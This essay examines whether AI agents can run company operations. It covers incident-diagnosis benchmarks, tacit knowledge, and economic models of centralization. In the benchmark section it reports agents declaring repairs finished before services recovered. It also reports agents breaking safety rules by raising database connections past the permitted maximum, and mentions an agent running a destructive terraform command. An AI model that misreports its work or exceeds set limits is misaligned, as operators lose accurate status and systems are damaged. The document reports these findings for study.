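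SNAFUcatchers also explain how experts manage despite their patchy knowledge. The experts start from fragments, form several hypotheses, and quickly drop or revise them as evidence comes in. This is more a skill than a store of facts. Woods' theorem applies to AI agents as much as to people, so agents need to be at least as good as experts at revising a wrong picture. The evidence on that skill is less favorable to agents.

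### Missing data, wrong causes and unfinished repairs

*Missing data* prevents both people and agents from diagnosing a fault. The CNCF author recalls a 2 a.m. call with eight suppliers whose dashboards all showed that their own part was fine. The cause showed up in measurements from a subcontractor's network, which nobody had connected to any monitoring. An agent on that call could not have found it either. Little data is missing in the benchmarks. In SREGym, for instance, agents can query measurements, logs and request records and run commands on the cluster, so a lack of data can't explain most of their failures.

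*Poor causal reasoning* explains more of the failures. When Clark and colleagues added harmless disturbances, Claude Code's rate of correct diagnosis fell from 72.6% to 62.6%, and every other agent's rate fell too. All the agents treated the first plausible anomaly as the fault. Some found evidence of the real cause but dismissed it because it didn't fit the disturbance they were already investigating. When the researchers made a disk return occasional errors, Stratus and Claude Code blamed the application in every run, and neither proposed examining the disk.

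The agents also struggled when two causes combined to produce a failure. One SREGym problem sets an application to give up on a connection after 50 milliseconds and retry up to 30 times. The application receives 3,000 requests a second, and a brief shortage of processing power makes the replies late. In the worst case, the retries add 90,000 attempts a second, which keep the replies late after the shortage has ended. To diagnose the failure, an agent has to connect the retry settings with the shortage. No agent identified both causes in failures of this type.

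*EviRCA* (2026) cites studies that attribute diagnostic failures largely to the design of the agent software, because stronger and weaker models make many of the same mistakes. If that is right, the failures should be easier to fix, since software is easier to change than a model. But success still varies with the combination of model and software, from 26% to 59% on Incident-Arena when averaged over reasoning settings.

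A correct diagnosis is neither necessary nor sufficient for a repair. Without the disturbances, Claude Code fixed 54% of the SREGym problems it had misdiagnosed, either by applying a standard remedy for the symptom or by trying again when the failure persisted. Fu and colleagues cite a study in which 39.5% to 62% of correctly diagnosed incidents still got an invalid repair.

*Acting without checking* explains much of the rest. Agents in Incident-Arena had an hour available and made their first correct change after a median of 3.3 minutes. In 55% of runs they made every change in the reference solution, yet 41% of those runs failed. About half of these failed because the agent declared the job done before the service had recovered, for example while a backlog was still draining or duplicate records from the fault remained. In nearly all the others, the agent broke a safety rule, often by spoiling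 a correct repair. Some agents corrected the number of database connections and then raised it past the permitted maximum.

More effort did little to prevent this. Moving from the lowest reasoning setting to the highest raised the success rate only from 39.2% to 43.8% and more than doubled the cost. Among runs with the full solution in place, those with nine or more further checks passed less often than those with fewer than five (52% against 63%), perhaps because agents check more when something still looks wrong. The agents needed to check whether the service stayed healthy under traffic and after a restart. The 2017 team also skipped this check when they assumed that the improvement after each restart meant the problem was fixed.

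Missing context may explain some of the safety failures. Fu and colleagues deliberately kept the instructions short and hid the checks, so agents may not always have had enough information to determine which changes were off limits. Most of the other failures in these tests look like failures of skill, which better models and agent software could reduce without more information about the system. Missing data is probably a bigger problem in real companies than in benchmarks, because the researchers connect every data source before the test begins.

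## Can unwritten knowledge be passed on to agents?

Palcuie stopped Claude from misreading the graphs when the cache fails by adding one line to a context file. He is also wary of the next misleading graph, but he had no line that would make Claude wary of it. Experienced staff know a good deal that no connector can reach because nobody has written it down. In the earlier example, this unwritten knowledge was 1 − *r*, where *r* is the share of the relevant context that an organization has recorded. How long this gap lasts depends on why the knowledge is unwritten, since some of it may be impossible to write down.

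### Knowing more than we can tell

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." People can pick a friend's face out of a crowd but usually can't explain how. Polanyi also described how cyclists stay upright. They steer towards the side they are falling to, and the curvature needed to correct a given lean is inversely proportional to the square of their speed. Cyclists follow this rule without knowing it, and learning it doesn't help a beginner.

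In 2014 the economist David Autor named this Polanyi's paradox and used it to explain which work computers had taken over. Programmers had to spell out every step, so computers took over bookkeeping and clerical tasks, whose rules people could state. They made little progress on cleaning hotel rooms or persuading clients, because nobody could state the rules for those. Autor wrote that engineers could get around this by simplifying a machine's surroundings until it needed no judgment, or by letting the machine infer the rules from examples. At the time, he found the results of the second approach uneven.

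Language models have since taken the second approach much further. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond point out in *Generative AI at Work* (2023) that a model can write a tactful email refusing an employee a raise, although no programmer has defined what professional writing looks like. So machines can now learn skills that nobody can put into words, given enough examples of people using them. The internet has many examples of polite refusals, but very few of how a particular company's engineers decide that a graph is misleading.

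### Three kinds of unwritten knowledge

Harry Collins, a sociologist who studies how scientists learn from one another, divided tacit knowledge into three kinds in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010).

He called the first *relational*. It covers anything people could state but haven't, perhaps because they are keeping it secret, assume everyone knows it, or don't realize it matters. In the 1970s Collins followed laboratories trying to build a new type of laser. None built a working one from published articles alone, and the groups that succeeded had all been in contact with people who already had one. Visitors copied details such as the length of certain wires before anyone knew the length was important.

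*Somatic* knowledge is in the body, like the cyclist's balance. Collins sees nothing mysterious in it. If a bicycle toppled slowly enough, people could keep it upright by following written instructions, and a fast enough machine can already do the calculations.

*Collective* knowledge belongs to a community. Cycling in traffic, for example, requires a sense of when drivers will give way, which differs between cities and changes over time. Collins argues that people acquire collective knowledge only by living among others who have it, and he considers this kind of knowledge the real obstacle for machines.

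Here is a rough attempt to sort examples of operational context into his three kinds:

| Example | Kind | How an agent could get it |
|---|---|---|
| The fast billing query locks customers out at the end of the month | Relational | One sentence from the engineer |
| A supplier's status page is often wrong | Relational | One sentence, if someone thinks to mention it |
| "Deprecated" values must stay in Meta's data pipeline | Relational | Meta's agents worked it out from code and comments |
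| The marketing manager needs finance's renewal count, not sales' | Relational | Asking her |
| A disk sounds as if it is about to fail | Somatic | A sensor, perhaps |
| Whether a change suits a project's style | Partly collective | Many accepted and rejected changes |
| How much risk colleagues will accept before a big launch | Collective | Long exposure to their decisions |

Most of the examples are relational knowledge, so someone could write them down. Bodily knowledge matters little to people who run software, though it would matter more in a factory or a hospital.

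People who write about companies often use "tacit" for all of this. In *Corporate Language Model (CLM)*, Avini and Trez (2026) promote a design for capturing such knowledge and say that it accounts for most of what makes an organization effective. But they also say that it is found in chat threads, voice notes and fragments of meetings. If so, someone has already put it into words, and an agent's problem is finding it.

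Still, writing down everything relational would be a huge job. A maintainer knows thousands of small facts about her system and can't tell which ones a newcomer will need. The engineer in the billing example explained the lockouts only because the agent had just caused them. Facts like that tend to come out after something breaks, which is a slow and damaging way to raise *r*.

Collective knowledge is harder to judge. An agent that reads the company's Slack channels and gets corrections from colleagues takes part in the community to some degree. A new remote employee learns in much the same way, but also hears what people say on calls and over lunch.

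### Naur's theory of a program

The computer scientist Peter Naur drew a stricter limit. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), he argued that programmers mainly produce a "theory" of their program, and that code and documents are secondary. In this sense of the word, which Naur took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, people who have a theory can do something well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

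Naur lists three abilities of such a programmer that documents can't fully convey. She can explain what each part of the program corresponds to in the world. She can explain why each part is the way it is. And when someone asks for a change, she can see how the request resembles what the program already does, so that her change fits the design.

Naur's argument depends mostly on the ability to see that resemblance. He compares it to recognizing faces, tunes or the taste of wine, which nobody can reduce to a list of criteria. In his view, a document can't pass this ability on because it is only a set of statements. New programmers have to work closely with people who already have the theory, much as music students work with a teacher. When the team breaks up, the program "dies", even if computers go on running it. Naur calls rebuilding the theory from documents alone "strictly impossible".

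His main evidence comes from a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. Group A had written it, and group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language. Group B received the annotated code, extensive written discussion of the design, and personal advice. In several major cases, group B still proposed patches that would have ruined the compiler's simple structure. Group A spotted the problems instantly and suggested simple solutions that used what was already there. Other programmers later took over without group A's help, and after about ten years their additions had made the original structure useless.

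The story is weaker evidence against documentation than Naur suggests. He says that the documentation discussed at length the facilities that group B overlooked. Group B had the information but didn't see that it applied. In terms of the earlier example, the problem was a low *u*, the share of accessible context that a worker uses correctly. In Naur's other case, the people who diagnosed faults in a factory-monitoring system of about 200,000 lines had known it since the design stage and couldn't imagine any further documents that would help them. But people who already know a system are poor judges of what would help someone who doesn't.

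The comparison with faces is also less convincing now, because software recognizes faces about as well as people do, and it learned from examples without anyone listing criteria. Naur's argument counts against written rules, but it doesn't rule out learning from examples, and a large program contains thousands of examples of its makers' decisions.

METR's review of AI-written code partly supports Naur. He wrote that there are usually many correct ways to make a change, and that only people with the theory of the program can tell which ones fit. The maintainers in METR's review likewise rejected some working changes for ignoring the project's standards. But later models did better on code quality without any coaching, so they seem to have learned part of the theory.

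Naur calls reviving a program from its documents impossible, but then says that revival is at best costly and may lead to a theory different from the original. A different theory may be good enough for a company that only needs its billing system to keep working.

### What a support assistant learned from the best workers

The best evidence that machines can pick up unstated know-how comes from customer support. Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied a large business software company whose support staff, most of them in the Philippines, answered technical questions from small firms by chat. Mainly in late 2020 and early 2021, the company gave some of the staff an assistant built on GPT-3, which suggested replies and linked to internal technical documents. Staff could ignore its suggestions, and on average they followed 38%.

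The assistant's developer had trained it on past chats labeled with their results, such as whether the worker solved the problem and how long it took, and had given more weight to chats by top performers. Nobody had to explain what those workers did differently, though the researchers mention one habit, asking more questions before offering a solution.

Staff received the assistant at different times, so the researchers could compare people who had it with people who didn't yet. Their data cover 5,172 workers and three million chats. The assistant raised problems solved per hour by 15%, or 0.30 on a base of 1.97. The least skilled fifth of workers gained 36%, while the most skilled fifth had no significant gain and saw their resolution rates and customer ratings fall slightly. Workers with the assistant and two months' experience did as well as workers without it who had more than six months'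 experience.

This is what one would expect if the assistant were passing the best workers' methods to everyone else. Weak and strong workers' chat messages also became more alike, with their similarity rising from 0.55 to 0.61 on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. That is a sizable change, because one worker's messages in different months score only 0.67. The researchers call this evidence suggestive, since customers' questions may have changed too.

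Workers kept some of the know-how. When technical faults cut off the assistant, people who had used it for a few months still finished chats faster than before they had it, but only if they had followed its suggestions closely from the start.

The study doesn't show how much of the 15% came from unstated know-how. The assistant also helped people find documents and write more natural English, and either could have saved time. It mainly taught skills for a job that thousands of people do, along with some knowledge of the company's products.

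Operational context provides far fewer examples than the support assistant had. It learned from a huge number of chats with recorded outcomes, about a product that changed little, and it gave no suggestions on topics where it had too little data. The time savings reflect this, at 10% on the most common problems, 14% on moderately rare ones, and 11% on the rarest. An outage that has happened once gives a model one example, and Palcuie's sense of which graphs to distrust may come from a few dozen examples.

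### Recording people at work

Most jobs don't produce a transcript and a score for each task, so employers have begun to record more of what staff do. In April 2026 Meta told employees in the United States that it would capture their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in certain work applications to train AI agents. Meta said it would not use the data to assess performance, according to Allwork.Space's *Meta To Track Employee Keystrokes, Mouse Movements To Train AI Models* (2026). Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* reports that the program also took occasional screenshots. It quotes a memo by Meta's technology chief about a future in which agents "primarily do the work" and employees direct and review them.

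Staff could not opt out at first, and more than 1,800 signed a petition to end the program. They worried it would capture passwords, immigration documents and card details, and some feared it would train their replacements. In June, Meta let them pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. Then an engineer discovered that people across the company could read the collected data, including private conversations. Washenko's *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program after it let the whole company* (2026) reported on 22 June that Meta had suspended the program. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) adds that the program was still suspended two months later, and that Meta says participation would be optional if it returned. Meta has not said whether it trained any models on the data.

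Meta wanted the recordings mainly to teach agents general computer skills, such as choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts. Those skills are a matter of ability rather than operational context. The recordings would also contain some context, such as which dashboard an engineer opens first when a certain alert fires, but they would capture her reasons much less well. If she looks at a struggling server and leaves it alone because a backup is running, the recording shows her doing nothing.

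Conversations contain more of the reasons. *AI clones spark debate on workplace ethics* (Hou, 2026) describes a gaming media company in Shandong, China, where staff chatted with an AI model trained on a former colleague's working habits and conversations. It introduced itself as his digital avatar and invited questions at any time. Such a model could repeat an explanation he once typed to a colleague, but it would have to guess about anything he never discussed in writing, and it might guess in his confident tone.

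### Inferring rules from past decisions

An agent can also study people's past decisions and work out the rule they followed, even if nobody has explained the rule or is aware of it. Companies already keep records of many such decisions, including which code, refunds, discounts and system change requests were approved or rejected.

Unwritten rules are hard to infer from past decisions because several rules often fit the same decisions. Suppose a company reviews requests to change its billing system every Friday. The log shows that engineers refused every request on the last Friday of each month and approved nearly all the others. The rule could be "no changes on the last Friday of the month". It could also be "no changes in the last seven days of the month", when the system is preparing invoices. Those seven days always include exactly one Friday, the last one, so both rules fit the log equally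 well, and would still do so after ten more years of Friday reviews. They give different answers when an urgent request has to be decided on a Tuesday in the last seven days of the month.

A log also leaves out requests that nobody made. Engineers who know that a change is forbidden don't ask for it, so the strictest rules may appear in the log least often. Past decisions also include mistakes and outdated habits. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that an assistant trained on old data could promote old practices where a product changes quickly.

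Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, are more optimistic about this route in the long run. They argue that AI increasingly extracts know-how from records of what experts do, and they treat unwritten local knowledge as something companies will largely be able to transfer. They accept that models still do badly on rare cases, where people can generalize from very few examples, but they expect this human advantage to shrink as models learn to do the same. Better generalization would help with Palcuie's graphs, but it wouldn't help an agent choose between the two billing rules, because the log doesn't contain the answer.

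### Asking

Asking an engineer one question would settle which billing rule is right. Asking also fits Naur's theory best. By his definition, people who have the theory of a program can answer questions about it, so an agent could draw on their knowledge one question at a time, without anyone writing it all down first. Group B did this when it sent its designs to group A for review.

The agent has to notice that something is missing before it can ask. Bakal writes that otherwise the agent tends to guess and break a company convention, then break another after the user corrects it. Each round fills the context window with failed attempts and takes time from the senior engineers who make the corrections.

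*QuestBench* (Belinda Li, Been Kim and Zi Wang, 2025) tests part of this skill with problems that each lack one fact. The model has to pick the question that would supply it. Leading models did well on school mathematics but chose correctly only 40% to 50% of the time on logic and planning problems. They often failed on problems that they could solve when nothing was missing, so knowing what to ask seems to be partly separate from knowing how to solve the problem. In another 2025 study, Sanidhya Vijayvargiya and colleagues removed details from software issues and let coding agents question a simulated user. The agents had trouble telling incomplete requests from complete ones, but when they did ask, they got useful details and fixed more issues. Newer models may well be better at noticing that something is missing and at choosing what to ask. Agent software can also require the agent to ask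 a question before certain actions.

How often an agent should ask an engineer depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose a question takes five minutes of the engineer's time and the agent's guess is wrong one time in ten. If a wrong guess takes 30 minutes to repair, guessing loses three minutes on average, which is less than asking takes. If a wrong guess causes a ten-hour outage, guessing loses an hour on average, and the agent should ask. But this calculation needs a reasonable estimate of how likely the guess is to be wrong. Claude was confident each time it mistook a cache failure for a surge in demand, so the calculation would have given it no reason to ask.

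Grigorev's accident shows that an agent can ask the wrong question. His agent asked him about `terraform destroy`, when it would have been more useful to ask whether the state file now described the live course platform. He might have answered that correctly, because he had fetched the file himself.

### Why a worker might keep quiet

Recording and inference can work without a person's help, but asking workers what they know requires them to answer honestly and reasonably completely. A worker who is hard to replace because she alone understands the billing system may prefer not to.

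Caixin Global's *When employees leave their AI clones carry on working* (2026) reports that Chinese companies want workers to turn their intuition and experience into prompts and workflows that remain after they leave. One student, Xu Kejia, took an internship writing animation scripts at a large technology company and found that her real task was to teach an AI to write with a human feel, which was often slower than writing the scripts herself. An open-source project called Colleague Skill, advertised as turning a co-worker's abilities into a file that an agent can load, spread widely in China this year. Jiang's *Colleague Skill* describes it as partly a meme among young workers worried about their jobs, so its popularity is better evidence of their fears than of how well it works.

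Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give an economic reason to expect people to learn less as well as share less. In their model, a café manager decides how much effort to put into learning her neighborhood's tastes. Her reward for a little more effort is one third of what that effort adds to the whole business, plus one sixth of what it adds when only she and headquarters work together, plus one half of what it adds when she works alone. The last part counts only if she owns the café and the knowledge it depends on, because that part represents what she could earn if she fell out with headquarters.

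As an invented example, suppose an extra hour of learning is worth $60 to the whole business, $60 to the manager and headquarters together, and $40 to the manager alone. If she owns the café and her knowledge, her reward is $20 + $10 + $20 = $50. If AI has made her knowledge transferable and headquarters owns both the café and the knowledge, her reward is $30. If she needs at least $40 to make the hour's effort worthwhile, she puts it in only in the first case, although the hour is worth $60 to the business in both. An employee doesn't own the café, but knowledge only she has can similarly strengthen her position when she asks for a raise.

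A company could pay for the knowledge. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest something similar for top support workers, whose chats train the assistant that helps everyone else catch up. But the economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a buyer can't judge what information is worth until he has it, and by then he has it for free. The billing engineer can't prove that her knowledge is valuable without giving some of it away. If the company paid a bonus for every fact, it might also get many trivial ones. Paying her for a period after she shares what she knows, or guaranteeing her job, would avoid some of these problems if she trusted the company to keep its word.

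Withholding may matter less than this suggests. Bakal cites Gabriel Szulanski's research on how practices spread inside companies, which found that the main obstacles were that people didn't understand why a practice worked, the recipients lacked the background to absorb it, or the two sides had a difficult relationship. Lack of motivation mattered less. But those employees weren't being asked to train a replacement, so the result may not fully apply here. Keeping knowledge secret can also be a burden. The only engineer who can fix the billing system gets called at two in the morning when it breaks, and she may be glad to tell an agent how to fix it.

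## Is the knowledge too scattered for any one system to hold?

Even if every engineer were willing to tell an agent what she knows, an agent in a large company would still have to work out whom to ask, because hundreds of people each hold part of the relevant knowledge. Some economists have argued since the 1940s that such dispersed knowledge prevents any central authority from making every decision well. The same might be true of an AI system running a company's operations from one place.

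### Hayek's argument

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Hayek answered economists who thought a planning board could direct a whole economy. He accepted that a board of well-chosen experts might have the best scientific knowledge, meaning knowledge of general rules. But people also use knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as that a machine is standing idle, that a surplus stock could cover a gap in supplies, or that a steamer is about to sail half empty. Almost everyone knows a few such things that others don't, and society benefits only if those people make, or help to make, the decisions that depend on them.

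Hayek thought this mattered because circumstances keep changing. If they stood still, a board could draw up one good plan and keep to it. He added that a board has to work from statistics, which lump together things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may matter a great deal to a particular decision. He therefore wanted to leave decisions to the "man on the spot". That person also needs some information about the rest of the economy, and prices provide it. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and thousands of firms use less of it without knowing whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for tin.

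An idle machine is a good example of what this reference calls live state. But Hayek was writing about whole economies, and a company works differently from a market. Managers already give orders from the center, and the marketing team can't learn from prices that this is a bad week to change the billing system. They learn it from a ticket, a chat message or a meeting, if at all.

Hayek's explanation of why central planning fails has two readings. In the first, there is too much local knowledge, and it changes too quickly, for anyone to collect and process it. In the second, much of the knowledge doesn't exist until somebody acts. A system that reads faster and has access to more records reduces the first problem, but it can't find knowledge that doesn't exist yet. Hayek's point about statistics has already lost some of its force, since an agent can read the individual records instead of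 the averages.

### Two cafés and a headquarters

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig built a model to show when central control is better than local control. In it, two managers each run a café, and they and a headquarters first settle who owns the cafés. Ownership matters because no contract can cover everything that might happen, and a café's owner decides whatever the contract leaves open. Each party then chooses how much effort to invest, for instance in learning a neighborhood's tastes, and at the end they divide the earnings.

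They divide them by a rule called the Shapley value. Imagine that the three parties arrive one at a time in random order, and pay each of them the average of what their arrival adds. There are six possible orders, and the managers can't do business with each other unless headquarters is there too. This is how the orders work out for one manager:

- In three of the six, she arrives before headquarters, so she adds only what she could earn alone.
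- In one, she arrives after headquarters but before the other manager, so she adds what she and headquarters can earn together.
- In two, she arrives last, so she adds whatever the whole business gains from having her.

This is where the weights of one half, one sixth and one third in the earlier café example come from.

The coordination multiplier, λ, is how many times as much a manager's extra effort is worth when she and headquarters control both cafés instead of only hers. It is at least 1, and would be higher if, say, the cafés could share deliveries and staff. The local autonomy parameter, α, is the share of her effort's value, from 0 to 1, that she could still get without headquarters.

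Let *v* be the value of an extra hour of her effort when she works with headquarters and they control only her café. She gets a third of what the hour adds to the whole business whoever owns the cafés, so that part can be left out of the comparison. The rest of her reward depends on ownership:

| Owner of the cafés | From working with headquarters | From what she could earn alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
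| Headquarters | λ*v*/6 | 0 | λ*v*/6 |
| The managers | *v*/6 | α*v*/2 | *v*/6 + α*v*/2 |

Central ownership gives her the stronger incentive if λ*v*/6 > *v*/6 + α*v*/2. Multiplying both sides by 6 and dividing by *v* gives **λ > 1 + 3α**.

Headquarters always has a stronger incentive to invest when it owns the cafés, so if the condition holds, all three parties invest more under central ownership. The business as a whole then does better, because each party bears the full cost of its investment but gets only part of the benefit, and without extra incentives they all invest too little. Central ownership can also do better below the threshold if headquarters' own investment is valuable enough.

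If α is 0.4, the threshold is 1 + 3 × 0.4 = 2.2. If *v* is $60, a manager who owns her café gets $10 + $12 = $22 for the hour, on top of her third. If headquarters owns both cafés, she gets $10 × λ, which is $15 when λ is 1.5 and $30 when λ is 3. The manager in the earlier example put in less effort under central ownership because λ was only 1.

### When knowledge can change owners

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig first assume that headquarters can run any café it owns. They then add local knowledge to their model. Each manager knows things about her neighborhood, and her café is useless to anyone who doesn't know them. They call knowledge alienable if it can be separated from its holder and owned by someone else, and inalienable if it can't.

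The result reverses if knowledge is inalienable. Suppose headquarters owns both cafés and is working with the first manager. The second café now adds nothing, because only the second manager knows how to run it. Without the multiplier, the first manager's reward falls from λ*v*/6 to *v*/6, or $10 in the example, compared with the $22 she would get as an owner. Headquarters' incentives are the same in both cases, so it is better for the managers to own the cafés, however large the gains from coordination would otherwise have been. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig present this as a formal version of Hayek's argument.

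If AI makes the knowledge alienable, headquarters can own both the knowledge and the café, and the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI does this by making old records readable and searchable, finding patterns that no person could list, and learning from records of experts' work. They suggest that Walmart's systems in Bentonville, Arkansas, which analyze detailed sales data, can now provide more information about spare stock and customers' habits than a local shopkeeper has.

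Companies were centralizing such decisions long before language models. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a system at headquarters to tell each store when to mix dough, which cookies to bake and when to hand out free samples. The company's co-founder said it had "removed the decision-making process from the store level."

Volume is a separate factor in the model. Suppose there are *N* cafés and headquarters can process information about only *K* of them. If the managers are all alike, the condition becomes λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)). With ten cafés and α at 0.4, the threshold is about 3.0 if headquarters can process information about five cafés, and about 1.5 if it can do so for all ten. Longer context windows and better search would therefore favor central control even if nobody wrote down anything new.

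The model specifies what would have to change, but Brynjolfsson and Hitzig don't estimate λ or α for any real business, so it doesn't show how much has changed. Their evidence is mostly about concentration, such as the rise in the four largest American retailers' share of sales from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Most of that rise came before language models, and it could have many causes. The model also treats local knowledge as either fully alienable or not alienable at all, but an engineer can give an agent her log of past incidents even if she may never be able to pass on her sense of which graphs to distrust.

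Most companies seem to have only begun to move even the easy pieces. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* reports that 19% of weekly users at what it calls frontier firms use skills, the instruction folders described earlier, compared with 3% at typical firms.

The model also shows who should own an asset, and so have the final say over it, given who has the knowledge. An engineer's authority over the billing system is economically justified in this model as long as nobody can move her knowledge elsewhere. If somebody can, the company will need another reason to leave her in charge.

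### Local control without local people

The economist Avi Goldfarb thinks knowledge could just as well move outward, from headquarters to local owners. His published comment on the model, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, points out that a franchise's headquarters has a great deal of tacit knowledge about marketing and supply chains, while the manual already spells out many of the decisions made in each café. An owner whose AI could forecast demand and manage stock as well as headquarters does might not need headquarters.

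In the model, that would raise α. If the owner could get 80% of the value of her effort on her own instead of 40%, the threshold for central control would rise from 2.2 to 3.4. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge can flow outward, but they still expect central control to win where coordination matters a lot. Goldfarb's case depends on powerful AI being cheap and widely available, which he expects based on the history of computers and the internet.

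The two accounts differ on who will end up in control, but in both, AI takes over knowledge that used to belong to people. Marketing staff at headquarters lose their advantage in Goldfarb's account, and café managers lose theirs in the other.

An AI company has since used Hayek to argue for local control. Thinking Machines' *The Future Worth Building Is Human*, published in July 2026, describes productive knowledge as tacit, local, fleeting and privately held, and concludes that AI must be as widely distributed as that knowledge. It argues that chess and mathematics are exceptions because their goals are fixed and easy to state and their rules are fully known. In a shop or a kitchen, people constantly revise what they know, so a database of that knowledge is always out of date. Thinking Machines therefore wants organizations to own their models and keep training the weights on their own work,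 since it thinks prompts change a model's surface behavior but not its deeper habits. Within days of publication, the company released Inkling, a model with 975 billion weights. MINT Research (2026) reports that all of them can be downloaded.

Thinking Machines acknowledges that it benefits when customers use what is unique to them. Its argument is a good one against a single model that serves every company in the same way, but a weaker one for the people inside those companies. If a bank trains its own model on its engineers' work, it keeps its knowledge from AI labs but no longer depends on the engineers for it. Thinking Machines says that AI should work with people rather than replace them, but a bank that owns its model's weights could still decide to replace its engineers.

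Hayek's "man on the spot" needs to be close to the facts and free to act on them, and an AI agent can be both. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that even an economy in which AI makes all the decisions might leave many of them to local agents, because messages take time to travel and no central system can foresee every situation. A Mars rover, for example, has to act before instructions from Earth could arrive. A company could likewise give each of its systems an agent that watches only that system and has authority to repair it. This arrangement would be consistent with Hayek's account of dispersed knowledge even if the company kept no engineers.

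People on the spot do have one advantage, because a lot of dispersed knowledge is available only to someone who asks for it, and for now a person may get a fuller answer than an AI agent. Willison (2026) quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as saying that when employees connect ChatGPT to Slack, their colleagues dislike getting requests for help from it, even when they would happily do the same thing for the coworker. This is one executive's impression, and people may get used to such messages.

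### Knowledge that does not exist yet

The critics who take Hayek most seriously think the model misses his main point. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* names Brynjolfsson and Hitzig among the optimists it answers. It argues that such optimists often misstate the case for decentralization, and that a planner's real difficulty is that people create much of the relevant knowledge by trying things.

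Its best example is the Walkman, which Sony's co-founder Akio Morita launched in 1979 even though the company's market research consistently found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record. More data on what customers said they wanted would not have helped him, since people came to want the product partly because it existed. Boettke and Giguère make a similar argument about prices in *Markets and Machines*. Buyers and sellers create the price of lithium by competing over a limited supply, so an algorithm can't collect the price before they do, and a planner who abolished the market would lose the price too.

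Both essays are convincing about replacing markets with a computer, but they say less about an agent inside a company that still buys and sells in those markets. Morita didn't know that the Walkman would succeed. He had a hunch and the authority to act on it, and nobody else at Sony knew more than a machine would have.

The same thing happens on a smaller scale when engineers release a change to 1% of customers and watch the results. Before the trial, neither the best engineer nor the best agent knows how the system will behave. Whoever runs the trial finds out first, so people will have this kind of knowledge first only while they are the ones acting.

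Cosmos Institute replies that acting well takes more than permission to act. It retells the economist Israel Kirzner's story of a mother who pays a salesman five dollars for a toy that soothes her teething baby, then realizes it is only marbles in a clear container, which she could have put together at home for less than a dollar. She had all the facts but hadn't noticed what she could do with them. Cosmos doubts that a machine can have this alertness, because an opportunity nobody has recognized can't be inferred from known data. The story shows that alertness is rare, since the mother missed the opportunity too, but it doesn't show that only people have it.

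The essay also describes a bank manager who senses that something is wrong when a business owner asks for more time to repay a loan. She knows the town, her questions shape the conversation, and her reputation will suffer if she misjudges him. Cosmos Institute concedes that cars now drive themselves, although Polanyi used driving as an example of a skill that theory can't replace. It insists that reading people is different in kind from driving and not just harder, but it doesn't propose a test that could show whether this is true.

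The essay also makes a narrower point that is harder to answer, which is that somebody has to choose what to record before anyone can train a model on the bank's loans. The file might contain a transcript, some financial figures and whether the customer repaid, but not the handshake or the pauses. The model can't learn from what was left out, and the person who designed the file may not have known what mattered. The bank could reduce this problem by recording more, if its customers would tolerate it.

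### An organization that nobody understands

Huising (2019), in *Moving off the Map*, gives reasons to doubt that an organization makes sense as a whole, which people who defend local knowledge often assume even if no one person sees all of it. She studied six teams in five organizations whose job was to redesign how their organizations worked. Team members had been with their employers for about 14 years on average. They began by watching colleagues work and asking them about it, tracing step by step what people actually did.

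The maps surprised them by showing processes whose output nobody used, unofficial routes for getting things done, and several groups doing the same work. They had assumed that somebody had designed all this, but it came from people fixing one local problem after another over many years, each supposing that someone else was looking after the whole. When one manager took his chief executive through the finished map, the chief executive put his head on the table and said it was even worse than he had imagined.

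Huising's study is evidence against the idea that long experience gives people a good picture of their organization. It also shows that scattered knowledge can be collected, since small teams with permission to ask questions did so. The teams learned how the work was done but often not why, sometimes because there had never been a reason.

Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, used the chief executive's story in One Useful Thing's *The Bitter Lesson versus The Garbage Can* (2025) to ask whether an AI system needs to understand an organization at all. The "garbage can" is an old theory of organizations in which problems, solutions and decision-makers are mixed together, and decisions often result when these meet by chance. If most companies are like that, anyone who wants to automate their work must first uncover many unwritten rules.

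Rich Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" supports the opposite view. Sutton observed that researchers kept building human expertise into their programs and then losing to general methods with more computing power. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion, combined chess knowledge written in by its programmers with a search of 200 million positions a second. Google's AlphaZero later learned chess by playing itself, with no human strategy, and became stronger than any person.

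Mollick suggests that companies might be able to skip the explanation in the same way. OpenAI had trained its ChatGPT agent on results, for example by scoring the spreadsheets it produced rather than the steps it took. If that works generally, the chief executive only needs to define a good sales report and supply enough examples, and the AI will find its own way to produce one without him having to untangle his processes. In 2025 Mollick left open which side would win.

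Mollick has since moved towards the bitter lesson. In *The Dot and the Swarm* (2026), he admits he was wrong to expect that people would have to design how groups of agents work together. He also notes that companies put enormous effort into systems that feed models the right information at the right time, and that models then learned to look for it themselves.

But companies have not yet gained much from this as organizations. In *The Organizational AI Gap*, Mollick (2026) reports that executives tell him a few teams of two or three people have become ten to a hundred times more productive, while the company around them struggles to coordinate. He largely blames AI tools that serve one person at a time, so that a firm with 10,000 employees has 10,000 private accounts. If each account learns only from its own user, the agents' knowledge is as scattered as the employees' was.

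### When results can replace an explanation

AlphaZero could play as many games as it liked, and it found out at the end of each one whether it had won. Some work in a company is a little like that, but much of it isn't. These four examples differ in how much an agent could learn from results alone:

| Task | What shows whether it went well | When | Could an agent do without the history? |
|---|---|---|---|
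| Write the weekly sales report | Readers' ratings | The same day | Mostly |
| Repair a failing service | Whether it stays healthy under traffic | Within hours | Yes, if the check is strict enough |
| Speed up the billing query | Page speed, then lockouts | At the end of the month | Only by causing a lockout or thinking to test for one |
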